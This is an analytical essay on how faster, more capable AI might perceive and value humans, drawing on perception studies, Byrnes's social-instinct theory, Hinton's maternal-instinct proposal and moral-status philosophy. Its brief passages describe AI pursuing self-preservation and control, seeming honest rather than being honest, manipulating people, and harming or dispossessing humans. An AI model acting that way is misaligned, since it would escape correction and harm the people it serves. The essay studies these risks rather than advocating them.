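The whole explanation may be that people who walk strangely make a worse impression, which then affects every other judgement about them. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, noticed that the original questions had asked only about good qualities, such as intelligence. To separate the two explanations, they showed the original street films to 51 students and then to another 96, and asked about unpleasant mental traits too. Scheming takes a fair amount of thought, so if an odd speed makes someone seem to have less mind, it should also make them seem less scheming.

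Students instead rated slow and fast walkers higher on unpleasant traits overall, and lower on pleasant ones. These are some of the average ratings, on a seven-point scale:

| Trait | Slow walker | Average walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of planning (first study) | 4.12 | 4.98 | 4.59 |
| Conscious (first study) | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| Feels pain (first study) | 5.06 | 4.86 | 4.82 |
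| Smart (second study) | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Scheming (second study) | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |

Speed made almost no difference to how conscious the walkers seemed. If anything, the slow walker seemed slightly more able to feel pain. In the second study, how positively students felt toward the walker statistically accounted for 63% of the link between odd speed and unpleasant traits, but only 22% of the link between odd speed and pleasant traits.

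Hernandez and colleagues tested only human targets, so their explanation may not extend to robots and blobs. For people, it fits the evidence better than the original explanation. If it is right, a fast machine with the same bias might find people unpleasant or suspicious without doubting that they think and feel.

Other research suggests that slowness can make people seem more deliberate. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (2016), Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed people footage of a real killing or a violent football tackle. Those who watched in slow motion thought the act more intentional, partly because they felt that the person had had more time to act. This happened even when they knew how much time had really passed. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports the team's estimate that, out of 1,000 simulated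 juries, 39 would begin deliberations unanimously ready to convict after watching at normal speed, compared with 150 after slow motion.

Later results from football (soccer) are mixed. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, referees tended to choose harsher penalties after slow-motion clips. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, showed 80 elite English officials 60 incidents from foreign leagues. They judged 53.8% deliberate at quarter speed and 56.3% at full speed, which isn't a reliable difference. Slow motion made the worst fouls look somewhat more serious and moderate ones look less serious.

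If the original effect is real, there is a different reason to worry about a fast observer. Someone who blurts out an insult has hardly any time to think better of it, but a machine that experienced the remark as lasting hours might see it as a considered decision.

### What 10,000 times faster would mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a mind running at 10,000 times human speed in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes. It could read a book in a few seconds. If a human friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours. (From a height of one meter, the fall would actually take about an hour and a quarter.)

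The calculation is just multiplication. A two-second pause becomes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. The table compares this with other speeds, starting with the slowest film in the second timescale study, which slowed its target about 14 times:

| Human event | 14 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second pause | 28 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |
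| One minute of speech | 14 minutes | 1.7 hours | 7 days | 19 years |
| Eight hours' sleep | 4.7 days | 33 days | 9 years | 9,100 years |

To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a person talking normally would seem to produce about one word an hour. Someone walking across a room would seem to cover half a meter an hour, roughly the speed at which humans see the tip of a wall clock's minute hand move.

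We can't predict from the experiments how anyone would react to that. The 10,000-fold gap is about 700 times larger than the largest slowdown Morewedge and colleagues tested, and their participants were humans watching unfamiliar things for a minute or two. With a gap that large, the bias could get much stronger, level off, or stop mattering because the observer relied on other evidence.

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, gave the same figure in an interview, BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*. He predicted that artificial beings would think and act about 10,000 times faster than people, and compared this to the gap between people and plants. The comparison a little understates how fast people would seem. The fastest bamboo grows about four centimeters an hour, and to a mind 10,000 times faster than ours, a walking human would still appear to move more than ten times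 faster than bamboo growing at that rate appears to us.

### Critch's slow-motion film

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses a film to make a similar point. Critch had spent about 12 years trying to persuade people that AI could wipe out humanity. They often asked how it might happen, thought of a way to prevent that particular scenario, and stopped worrying. So Critch showed some of them a slow-motion film of people at a railway station, who hardly seem to move, and then asked them to imagine a year in which machines all over the world made decisions 10 million times faster than people. For the machines, that year would last 10 million years, and the humans around them would seem about as active as plants or rocks.

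The film's frame rates suggest it slows people by only about 26 times, which is apparently enough to make them look like statues. Critch tried the argument on around 30 people, half of whom saw the film, and thought those who saw it spent longer working out for themselves what could go wrong. This is informal evidence that the film gets people thinking, but it doesn't show whether they reach the right conclusion.

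The figure of 10 million seems to come from comparing a computer chip, which can switch about a billion times a second, with a brain cell that fires about 100 times a second. This compares parts rather than whole minds. A single thought might take a computer many steps, and running an entire mind at that speed would use a lot of power and produce much heat. Some of Critch's critics considered 100 times faster much more plausible. Even at that speed, a minute of human speech would seem to the faster mind to last 100 minutes.

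A more important objection is that faster thought doesn't bring equal gains in ability. A machine that thinks 100 times faster can't make a drone fly 100 times faster. That would take about 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Crops would still take months to grow. Some problems also get harder so quickly that speed barely helps. If each extra item in a puzzle doubles the work, a machine 10,000 times faster can handle only about 13 more items in the same time.

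But a fast mind could do a lot without moving anything quickly. It could hold thousands of conversations at once and consider each reply from several angles before the other person noticed a delay. Machines that didn't need human help also wouldn't have to wait for it, which gives their owners a reason to remove people from the process. So the objection weakens Critch's figure more than it weakens the general concern that machines could outpace people.

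The comparison with plants combines two claims, that humans would be too slow to keep up with machines and that machines would disregard them. The first could be true without the second, just as parents pay attention to toddlers who can't keep up with them.

Physical limits also give a fast machine a reason to think about human minds. People look for minds partly when they need to predict behavior, and Morewedge and colleagues point out that there is little need to predict something slow enough to dodge. But a machine that needed people to run its power stations couldn't simply dodge them, and would have to work out what they wanted. It would lose this reason if it stopped needing them, which would depend on how much power it had rather than how fast it thought.

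### Replaying people and reading their words

People can speed up film to see movement that is too slow to watch. *Are Neurons Overrated?* (Pollan, 2026) describes a video of a corn root finding its way through a maze to some fertilizer. The plant scientist Stefano Mancuso, who made the maze, told Pollan that nobody would doubt the intelligence of a mouse or a dog that did the same. Whether plants are intelligent is controversial, but the root looks purposeful in the video, which it never would to someone watching it at normal speed.

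A fast machine could do this with people. It could record a minute of conversation while it did a week's worth of other work, then replay the minute at whatever speed made the faces and gestures easiest to follow. It might not find the wait tedious either, because a program can pause until a reply arrives instead of running for the whole five and a half hours.

But a faster mind would replay recordings of people at a higher speed only if it already had some interest in them. Time-lapse film has shown plants moving for over a century, and most people who have seen it still mow the lawn without a second thought. A machine built to react instinctively to a smile might also miss one that seemed to take hours to form, unless its designers made sure that it saw people at the right speed. Such inattention could weaken its sympathy even if it knew that people had minds.

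The comparison with plants is weakest when it comes to language, because plants don't write. Text can be read much faster than it was written, so a fast machine could read someone's diary in a moment even if it took them 40 years to write. People have no trouble finding a mind in the letters of someone who died centuries ago, even though they can't see the writer move. The participants in the timescale studies had little to go on except how something moved. A machine that could read would have far better evidence, including people's own accounts of what hurts them and what they want.

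Lovelock didn't expect fast machines to ignore people, though he thought negotiating with them would be almost impossible. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he suggested that the machines' scientists might put live humans on display, much as Kew Gardens displays plants to Londoners.

Conversation would still be slow. A machine could learn a great deal about people from what they had already written, but it would have to wait for their answer to a new question. In the eighteenth century, a letter from Calcutta to London could take six months, so officials of the East India Company often acted before hearing from their directors, either because they couldn't wait or because they found it convenient not to. They still knew that the directors had minds. If a machine asked a person's permission and got an answer a minute later, it would have had the equivalent of a week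 to go ahead without it.

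## What human social instincts might do in a more capable machine

A fast machine could learn from people's own words that they have minds and still not care what happens to them. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AGI safe, has a theory of how human brains turn the knowledge that someone is happy or suffering into a wish to help or hurt them. The theory is speculative, but specific enough that we can ask what the same instincts would do in a machine much faster and more capable than a person.

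### One circuit, four rewards

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that one innate circuit deep in the brain produces both compassion and spite. It would work in four steps:

1. Simple detectors respond to a face, a voice or a way of walking, and signal that another person is there. With experience, merely thinking about someone sets off the same signal.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal shuts out one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling the brain represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person, so the circuit treats it as theirs.
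3. The circuit converts that feeling into reward, a brain signal that makes things seem good or bad. A friend's pleasure feels good and a friend's pain feels bad. With an enemy it's the other way round.
4. Arousal makes the reward stronger or weaker, depending on how much seems to be at stake. Someone may feel equally friendly toward a neighbor and a boss but react more to the boss's mood.

The same circuit could make people want to be liked. Someone who makes eye contact with you is almost certainly thinking about you, so any pleasure they show is probably about you too. *Social drives 1* (2025), also by Byrnes, therefore divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

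| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes calls these proposed instincts "oversimplified at best" and doubts that psychological experiments could confirm them. A reader suggested testing whether stage fright increases with the number of faces a speaker looks at. Byrnes replied that the theory could explain either result, because eye contact might frighten speakers, but frightened speakers might also avoid eye contact. Byrnes also admits to rarely having two plausible hypotheses for an experiment to choose between.

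This is a serious weakness. The same reader asked why people sometimes feel compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered that people can switch very quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they pay attention to. That may well be true, but a theory that allows such fast switching is compatible with almost any behavior. The theory is probably more useful as a list of ways sympathy can fail, since research on dehumanization independently supports most of them.

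### Five ways sympathy fails

*Social drives 1* lists five reasons why someone's suffering might not arouse sympathy. No machine with human social instincts exists, so we can only reason about how greater speed, ability or power would affect each reason.

The simplest form of dehumanization is not thinking about the other person at all. Speed would make this more likely, because a machine that waited the equivalent of hours for each reply would spend most of its time thinking about something else. Power would also make it more likely if the machine no longer needed people. Greater ability could make it less likely, but only if the machine wanted to use that ability to keep track of people, perhaps thousands at once.

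An observer can also pay attention to someone without instinctively registering them as a person, for example by focusing on a deformity or seeing them as an automaton. A machine might do this if it ran too fast for its face detectors to respond to a smile. A machine that could predict people almost perfectly might also find them mechanical, as we find a vending machine. But this may be the easiest failure to prevent. Byrnes thinks programmers could use ordinary machine learning to detect faces and voices, and they could check whether the detectors still worked at the machine's speed.

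When someone seems like an enemy, sympathy reverses and their suffering feels good. Extreme power might make this less likely in a machine, because people could do little to threaten it. The risk would be greater earlier, while people could still switch it off or retrain it. The machine's speed could add to the risk if it made a person's careless insult look deliberate. Greater ability would help the machine tell real threats from imaginary ones, but some would be real. Byrnes would leave schadenfreude and provocation out of a machine, so that it at least wouldn't enjoy anyone's pain.

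The machine's power would probably do the most damage by making people seem unimportant to it. In Byrnes's theory, arousal depends on how much seems to be at stake in an encounter, and little would be at stake with someone who controlled nothing the machine wanted. It would still feel some sympathy, but perhaps too little to affect its decisions. Being less capable than the machine wouldn't by itself make people seem unimportant, since a baby's crying seems urgent to its far more capable parents.

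Finally, an observer may wrongly believe that someone is doing well. A more capable machine should be better at noticing pain, and a faster one would have time to check. But people hide their unhappiness from those who control their lives, so power could make the machine's information worse. It could also misjudge how people are doing by imagining itself in their place. Byrnes points out that people already tend to want for others what they would like themselves, and a machine's tastes might be much further from ours than other people's are.

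### Why sympathy gives people a reason to look away

Greater ability could also make a machine better at deceiving itself. Sympathy makes someone else's suffering unpleasant, and a person can end that feeling by helping or by thinking about something else. Byrnes argues that people are therefore motivated to bring about any of the five failures. They look away from a homeless man, decide that he is a fraud, or tell themselves that he prefers living outdoors. Meat eaters who doubt that cows have much of a mind may be doing something similar.

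Zhou and Hare's study of preschoolers suggests that understanding minds well does not protect against dehumanizing others. A very intelligent machine could also invent better excuses than people do, but it would often need them less. Helping might be easier than looking away if the machine could end someone's suffering with almost no effort or sacrifice.

Byrnes thinks the main puzzle is why people keep paying attention to someone who is suffering. They do so partly because they enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. Anxiety also draws their attention back to a suffering friend, and other social drives, such as love, contribute too.

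The wish for approval also restrains sympathy, because it makes people respect each other's preferences and take pride in doing so. Someone moved only by sympathy would favor slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, whether or not those people wanted the drugs. In notes on alignment from 2026, Byrnes warns that a powerful machine moved only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.

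The 2026 notes discuss whether this restraint would survive a huge imbalance of power. The pessimistic argument is that people behave well partly because they might get caught, and a superintelligent machine could be sure that it wouldn't be. It could also win people's admiration by brainwashing them. The optimistic argument is that people take pride in being honest even when honesty annoys their listeners. They may also care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, although they can't manipulate either one. Byrnes concludes that this kind of pride can survive such an imbalance, but only in a machine with the right setup.

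*Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests another reason for pessimism. In its theory, people want approval mainly from those who seem important to them, because arousal affects the desire for approval in the same way it affects sympathy. A machine that found people unimportant would therefore feel less sympathy for them and care less what they thought of it, so both safeguards would fail together. If it worked mostly with other machines, it might want their admiration instead.

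Programmers could try to choose whose approval matters to the machine, but Byrnes worries that a machine that wanted one person's approval would learn to seem honest rather than to be honest. Byrnes currently prefers a less direct plan, in which programmers give the machine a strong dislike of confusion and hope that it comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. The machine would then advise people on how to deal with more dangerous AI. Byrnes expects this plan to fail but considers the alternatives worse.

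### Whether empathy comes for free

All this assumes that programmers would have to build sympathy in. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disagrees, arguing in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy arises by default in brains like ours.

A brain can't experience every possible situation, so it has to learn to predict which ones will be rewarding. It also represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because entirely separate concepts for oneself and others would take at least twice as much storage and experience. So when the brain learns that its own pain is bad, the prediction spills over to other people's pain. Millidge expects more spillover to beings more similar to oneself, which fits the finding that people empathize more with their in-group and with closely related species.

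In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies with a comparison between tofu and feta. They look alike, but people who love tofu stop expecting to love feta once they try it and hate it. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy watching someone else get one. But other people's hugs bring the baby no pleasant touch, so its brain soon stops predicting one. Byrnes accepts that the concepts of one's own happiness and another person's continue to overlap, but thinks turning that overlap into lasting concern takes a specially evolved mechanism.

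Byrnes seems to have the better argument, at least for a mind that keeps learning. Millidge points out that rats will give up food if getting it shocks another rat. This shows that empathy isn't limited to humans, but evolution could have given rats a special mechanism too. Byrnes's argument is weaker for a machine that stops learning after training, because nothing would then correct any remaining spillover.

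More capable machines might not have more of this accidental empathy. Millidge suggests that larger models may generalize more broadly and so empathize more widely, but may also make finer distinctions. Byrnes expects such distinctions to eliminate accidental empathy. A machine in a data center would also differ greatly from a person, although learning from human writing might bring its concepts closer to ours.

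Neither of them thinks understanding someone is enough to produce concern. Millidge expects any sufficiently powerful learner to model other minds, because this makes their behavior easier to predict. A machine could simulate a person's distress perfectly and use the result only to exploit them.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, has a simpler proposal, which is to make machines care for us as mothers care for babies. He told a Las Vegas conference that smart AI systems would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control (Fortune, 2025). He therefore thought trying to dominate them was the wrong approach. According to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*, Hinton knew of only one case in which something less intelligent controls something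 more intelligent, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He also argued that most machines with this maternal instinct wouldn't want to remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

Unlike babies, though, people might remain dependent on the machine forever. Mothers also aren't equally devoted to other people's children. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), Hinton wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. But a machine that people can't dismiss could impose the same kind of unwanted protection that pitied groups have often received.

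Even a well-meaning machine might do too much for people. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's concern that AI could spoil us and make us passive. It argues that good caregiving helps people become capable of caring and of engaging meaningfully in life. Hinton seems to accept part of this objection. In an interview that Ma (2026) describes in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton said that a machine much smarter than us would often take control away from people because "that's the way to get stuff done".

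It is also unclear whether the instinct would last. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton questioned whether a drive to protect people could endure in systems that can change their own code. This view is less confident than the earlier claim that caring machines wouldn't want to remove that drive.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studied this question in a small simulated world. A few people get thirsty, and a software agent can bring them water or earn reward by doing its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the agent has to replace it first. Balogh proved that if nothing in the agent's goal or information depends on what happens to the people, it learns the same behavior whichever outcomes count as harmful, so somebody has to supply the care from outside.

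Balogh gave an agent a fixed definition of harm, used a "mother" network to teach it to judge which actions were acceptable, and added a veto that blocked unacceptable actions whenever an acceptable one was available. Balogh proved that the agent would stay within these limits however large the reward for its task became. If the agent instead only multiplied each action's value by its acceptability, a large enough reward would outweigh the harm. In an experiment that also tested harmful speech, agents with the protections did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

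The proof assumes that the agent can't tamper with the veto or with the rule that protects its judgement as it learns. Balogh has no general result on whether an agent would choose to keep such a mechanism, which is the question Hinton raised. The veto is also quite unlike a maternal instinct. The agent brings water because the veto rules out ignoring the request, whether or not the agent wants to help.

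### What current language models show

Language models already make choices that involve people, animals and other AI systems, so researchers can study what the models appear to value. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined how models trade off quantities of different things, such as lives in different countries. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

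The method behind these results can make small differences look large. The researchers assumed that the value of saving lives rises with the logarithm of the number saved. Suppose that saving ten times as many lives raises a model's score by one point. If the model scores one country's lives half a point lower than another's, it would take about three times as many of them to reach the same score. The preferences may also be unstable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared 50 outcomes, including ones about human life, animal welfare and AI agency, across five deployment contexts and found that a model's preferences change with the context.

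Models also seem to have absorbed ordinary attitudes toward animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models were good at recognizing speciesist statements but often judged them morally acceptable, especially when they concerned farmed animals. The researchers think this probably reflects the societies that produced the training text.

Some models favor AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports that changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%. Models also overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials that AI programs award by about 28% more than for similar computing programs. This could just reflect years of enthusiastic writing about AI careers, and a person can overestimate what bankers earn without caring more about them.

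In *AI–AI bias*, Walter Laurito and colleagues reported that language models favor text written by language models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the results and found that models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text. Models apparently share a taste for a certain kind of writing rather than a loyalty to their own kind. People may partly share that taste, since *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that they don't always prefer human-written text either, particularly when they can't tell who wrote it. Whatever its cause, the bias could hurt people. If a model sorts job applications, someone who writes their own cover letter may lose out to someone who used AI.

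None of this is good evidence about a machine with innate drives. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and further training then shapes how it responds. Its answer about the value of a life may therefore reflect what people have written, what its developers rewarded, or its role in the conversation. In Byrnes's hypothetical machine, someone's distress would itself produce a negative reward, and the machine would keep learning from such rewards throughout its existence. It might read everything people have written about compassion and feel none if its detectors didn't respond to humans. It might also pick up our prejudices from the same writing and still feel distressed when it saw someone in pain.

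The evidence is more relevant to what such a machine would believe. Byrnes also expects brain-like AGI to learn from human writing, which contains arguments for compassion as well as centuries of excuses for withholding it. A machine looking for a reason to ignore someone's suffering would find many in that writing.

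## Humans as ants: indifference, contempt and moral status

A machine might harm people without ill will. The physicist Stephen Hawking made this point in his answers to Reddit users, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking thought the real risk of AI "isn't malice but competence". The head of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but will still flood a valley with an anthill in it. A superintelligent AI whose goals differed from ours could harm us in the same way.

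### Two ways to flood an anthill

The builder in this story could be indifferent, never thinking about the ants, so that their interests don't enter the decision. Or the builder could consider the ants and conclude that they matter very little, which is contempt in the sense of a low ranking rather than the hostile emotion that people feel toward some groups. Hawking's phrase "too bad for the ants" sounds more like the second builder, though neither has any malice.

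An indifferent builder destroys whatever is in the way and leaves everything else alone. If the builder dams a valley, ants in a distant forest are safe, but ants in the valley get no help even if helping would require no sacrifice. A builder who ranks the ants low would do a little for them. Suppose the flood would reduce the ants' wellbeing by 1,000 units, and the builder gives each unit a hundredth of the weight of a human one. That builder would give up as much as 10 units of human wellbeing to spare them, perhaps by moving the dam slightly. A machine with enough resources might keep people alive and comfortable even if it ranked them very low, because doing so would use so little of what it had.

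Contempt is worse than indifference for useful beings. People farm pigs and experiment on rats, animals they know a great deal about, and mostly ignore the beetles under their lawns. People who notice a weaker being can exploit it, or lock it up supposedly for its own good, and justify either by its low rank.

Indifference and contempt also need different remedies. Bringing the weaker side's interests into the decision helps against indifference, for example through a law that makes builders survey the valley for wildlife. But a survey won't help if the builder reads it and doesn't care, just as evidence of pigs' intelligence left British pork eaters unmoved. Reducing the harm from contempt requires changing how much the weaker side counts to the stronger side, or limiting the stronger side's power regardless of what it thinks.

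### A builder with social instincts

Hawking's comparison of people to ants assumes a machine with no social feeling toward people. Most builders have no such feeling toward ants, because ants have no expressions or cries that people can recognize. The comparison therefore fits a machine whose social instincts don't respond to humans. Some of Byrnes's five failures of sympathy are of this kind, such as not thinking about someone or not registering them as a person.

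If the machine's instincts did respond to humans, contempt would probably be a greater danger than indifference, because sympathy would give the machine a reason to make excuses for any harm it did. Slaveholders lived among the people they enslaved and had many theories of why those people were inferior, whereas a builder who feels nothing for ants doesn't need such a theory.

Social instincts still seem worth having in such a machine, because with them a complaint or a cry of pain would have some effect on it. But they wouldn't rule out indifference, since the machine might rarely think about people.

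### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people hope that a powerful AI would trade with humanity instead of killing it, and others reply that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this reply misunderstands why we don't. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, digging tunnels and chasing away other insects. The main obstacle is that we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them.

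Grace roughly estimates what ants' work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. Grace raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at about 70 grams a day, and a small cafeteria probably drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day. Ants could therefore clean its floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States cost around $35 an hour. Both sides would also gain from a much simpler deal, in which the ants left the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden.

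An AI could talk to us, so the obstacle Grace identifies wouldn't exist. Grace also doubts that the AI's superior concepts would prevent communication, since "go over there and we won't kill you" isn't a difficult idea.

Bees suggest that communication isn't the whole explanation. Beekeepers can't negotiate with bees, but they house them, treat them for parasites and give them sugar syrup to replace the honey they take. People have learned to steer bees' behavior without talking to them, and might have done the same with more kinds of ants if the ants' work had been valuable enough.

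A more serious problem is that people may eventually have nothing to sell. Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans can at some point, and that we would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. The economic theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But *Comparative advantage and AI*, an online discussion, notes that the theory compares trading with leaving each other alone. It doesn't rule out the stronger party gaining even more by killing the weaker one and taking its property. Suppose a field can either feed a person whose work earns a machine $10 a day or hold solar panels that earn it $100. The machine then loses $90 a day by letting the person keep the field.

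Communication also makes threats possible. Nobody can order ants to work, because ants don't understand orders. People understand them, so a machine with overwhelming force could make people work for little more than food. European colonists talked and traded with Native Americans but took their land anyway.

Grace's argument works better as an answer to indifference. A machine that wants something from people has to consider what they want, and one that wants nothing from them can still warn them before it floods the valley where they live. Grace points out that even people with no useful skills can move out of the way, which may spare the machine the effort of killing them.

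### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer (2026) reverses the comparison by supposing that ants have somehow made humans do what ants want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. Seven imaginary memoirs describe the results. These humans devote their lives to ants, so neither indifference nor contempt is the problem, but Conitzer finds none of the outcomes completely satisfactory.

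In one memoir, humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them next to anthills and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average the system maximizes human satisfaction. The ants would be better off with no humans at all. The ants couldn't have predicted this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

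The ants could forbid humans from doing anything ants can't understand, which should prevent the farms. But in another memoir, a similar rule stops humans from using an antifungal treatment during an outbreak, and many colonies collapse.

The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. After some controversy, the Council decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Engineers then build the spaceships. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question makes sense, since ants would have to be very different creatures to understand the choice.

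People are better able than ants to give instructions. They can ask a machine to consult them before it changes their lives, even if they can't imagine what it might propose. Conitzer also considers the possibility that AI will understand each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, but Conitzer sees little reason to think that AI would stop at that level.

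Grace and Conitzer disagree less than they seem to. Simple concepts are enough for a bargain about staying out of each other's way, but not for deciding what to do with technologies that people can't understand. A machine that cared about people would still have to make those decisions.

### Dogs and apes

Ants are an extreme comparison. Dogs are also much less capable than people, but their owners feed them, pay for their operations and mourn them when they die. Dogs look at people's faces, respond to their voices and seem to trigger some of the same instincts that children do. A more capable machine with similar instincts might therefore care for people, although owners also decide whether a dog may breed and, often, when it dies.

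Apes are a more worrying comparison. They resemble us far more than dogs do, and many people admire them. Yet McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people would think it permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. People who say this usually accept that the chimpanzee has an interest in living but rank that interest below a human's, so their attitude isn't indifference.

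A large gap in ability doesn't by itself determine how the stronger side behaves. Its behavior depends more on whether it feels anything for the weaker side and whether it wants something the weaker side has. But none of these animals, including the dog, has much control over what happens to it.

### Whether a low ranking could be correct

A machine that ranked people below itself might be making the same mistake as Aristotle, or it might be right. Philosophers have debated whether any being could have a higher moral status than ours, meaning that it would count for more in its own right. They have mostly considered humans with enhanced minds, but similar arguments apply to machines, if machines have moral status at all. If moral status requires the capacity to feel, a machine that felt nothing would rank below a sheep, however intelligent it was.

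Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that all persons have the same moral status. As Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. A being crosses it by having certain capacities, such as the ability to reason about what to do and to take part in holding others accountable. How well it does these things makes no difference to its status. Some people reason much better than others, and we don't think this gives them a stronger right to life. For Buchanan, a being with far greater powers of reasoning would be an enhanced person with the same status as any other person.

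This would protect people even from a vastly superior machine, though not in every conflict. If the machine had much more to lose than a person, it might have the stronger claim despite their equal status.

Buchanan's view does not easily explain why differences in ability matter so much below the threshold and not at all above it. If the gap between a pig and a person makes it acceptable to eat the pig, an equally large gap between a person and a machine should also make some moral difference. McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that there is only one threshold, and that we happen to be above it with any superior beings while every animal is below.

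*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises a related problem. Wherever the threshold lies, a being just below it differs only slightly from one just above it, and a slight difference can't justify a huge drop in status. Buchanan accepts that the boundary may be fuzzy but thinks there are clear cases on either side. The paper rejects this defense, arguing that crossing a threshold can make only a moderate difference to status and that large differences must come mainly from how far apart two beings are. If so, we can't consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals.

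McMahan asks us to imagine "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save others, but would allow it if enough lives were at stake. Suppose saving 1,000 ordinary people is enough. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons could justify killing one ordinary person, whereas it might take 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary lives to justify killing one supra-person. Even 2,000 is only twice the threshold for killing an ordinary person, a far smaller difference in protection than that between a person and an ant.

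Agar expects a much bigger difference. He uses Thomas Douglas's idea of a weak threshold, above which moderate improvements don't change a being's status but very large ones might. Similarly, students in a language school's intermediate class vary in ability, and only a lot of progress moves them up. Agar then argues by induction. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more. Reasoning could improve without limit beyond ours, so it would be surprising if no higher status existed anywhere in that range.

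Researchers must not sacrifice one person to benefit others, however valuable the medical knowledge. Agar suspects that this protection depends on persons having the highest moral status of anyone involved. If beings with higher status existed, they might be justified in experimenting on us as we experiment on monkeys. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, since we have no obligation to bring them into existence.

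Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that higher statuses are possible but disputes this conclusion, for the reason stated in the paper's title, *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*. In a later paper on enhancement in general, *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) argues that objections based on harm are stronger than the ones critics usually make, but still not obviously decisive.

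The main weakness of the case for higher statuses is that nobody can say what would qualify a being for one. Each step on Agar's list adds a new kind of capacity, since sheep can feel and rocks can't, and people can discuss what they ought to do and sheep can't. Better reasoning would only be more of what people already have, and McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that this wouldn't be enough for a higher status. McMahan therefore suggests new capacities, such as a kind of free will that humans may only imagine they have, or the ability to experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them. McMahan admits that such speculations "prove nothing", and a machine wouldn't automatically gain either capacity by being faster or cleverer.

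Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe a higher status. Someone who understands the proof of a difficult theorem can reproduce its main steps. In the same way, if we understood the reasoning that set higher beings apart, we could do some of it ourselves and would already be among them. This explains why we can't describe a higher status, but we would also be unable to describe one if none existed.

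The induction is also weaker than it looks, because persons drew up the ranking of rocks, animals and persons and put themselves at the top. Agar compares it favorably with the search for alien life, which extrapolates from only one inhabited planet, but whether a planet is inhabited doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If we are wrong to use animals as we do, our treatment of them does not justify higher beings in using us.

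Agar also thinks we should defer to sincere beings that reason better than we do, just as weak mathematics students accept that 0.999 recurring equals 1. But mathematicians have nothing to gain from that result, whereas a machine might gain a great deal from concluding that people are expendable. The machine could be sincere and still biased, as powerful people may be when they adjust their principles to suit themselves.
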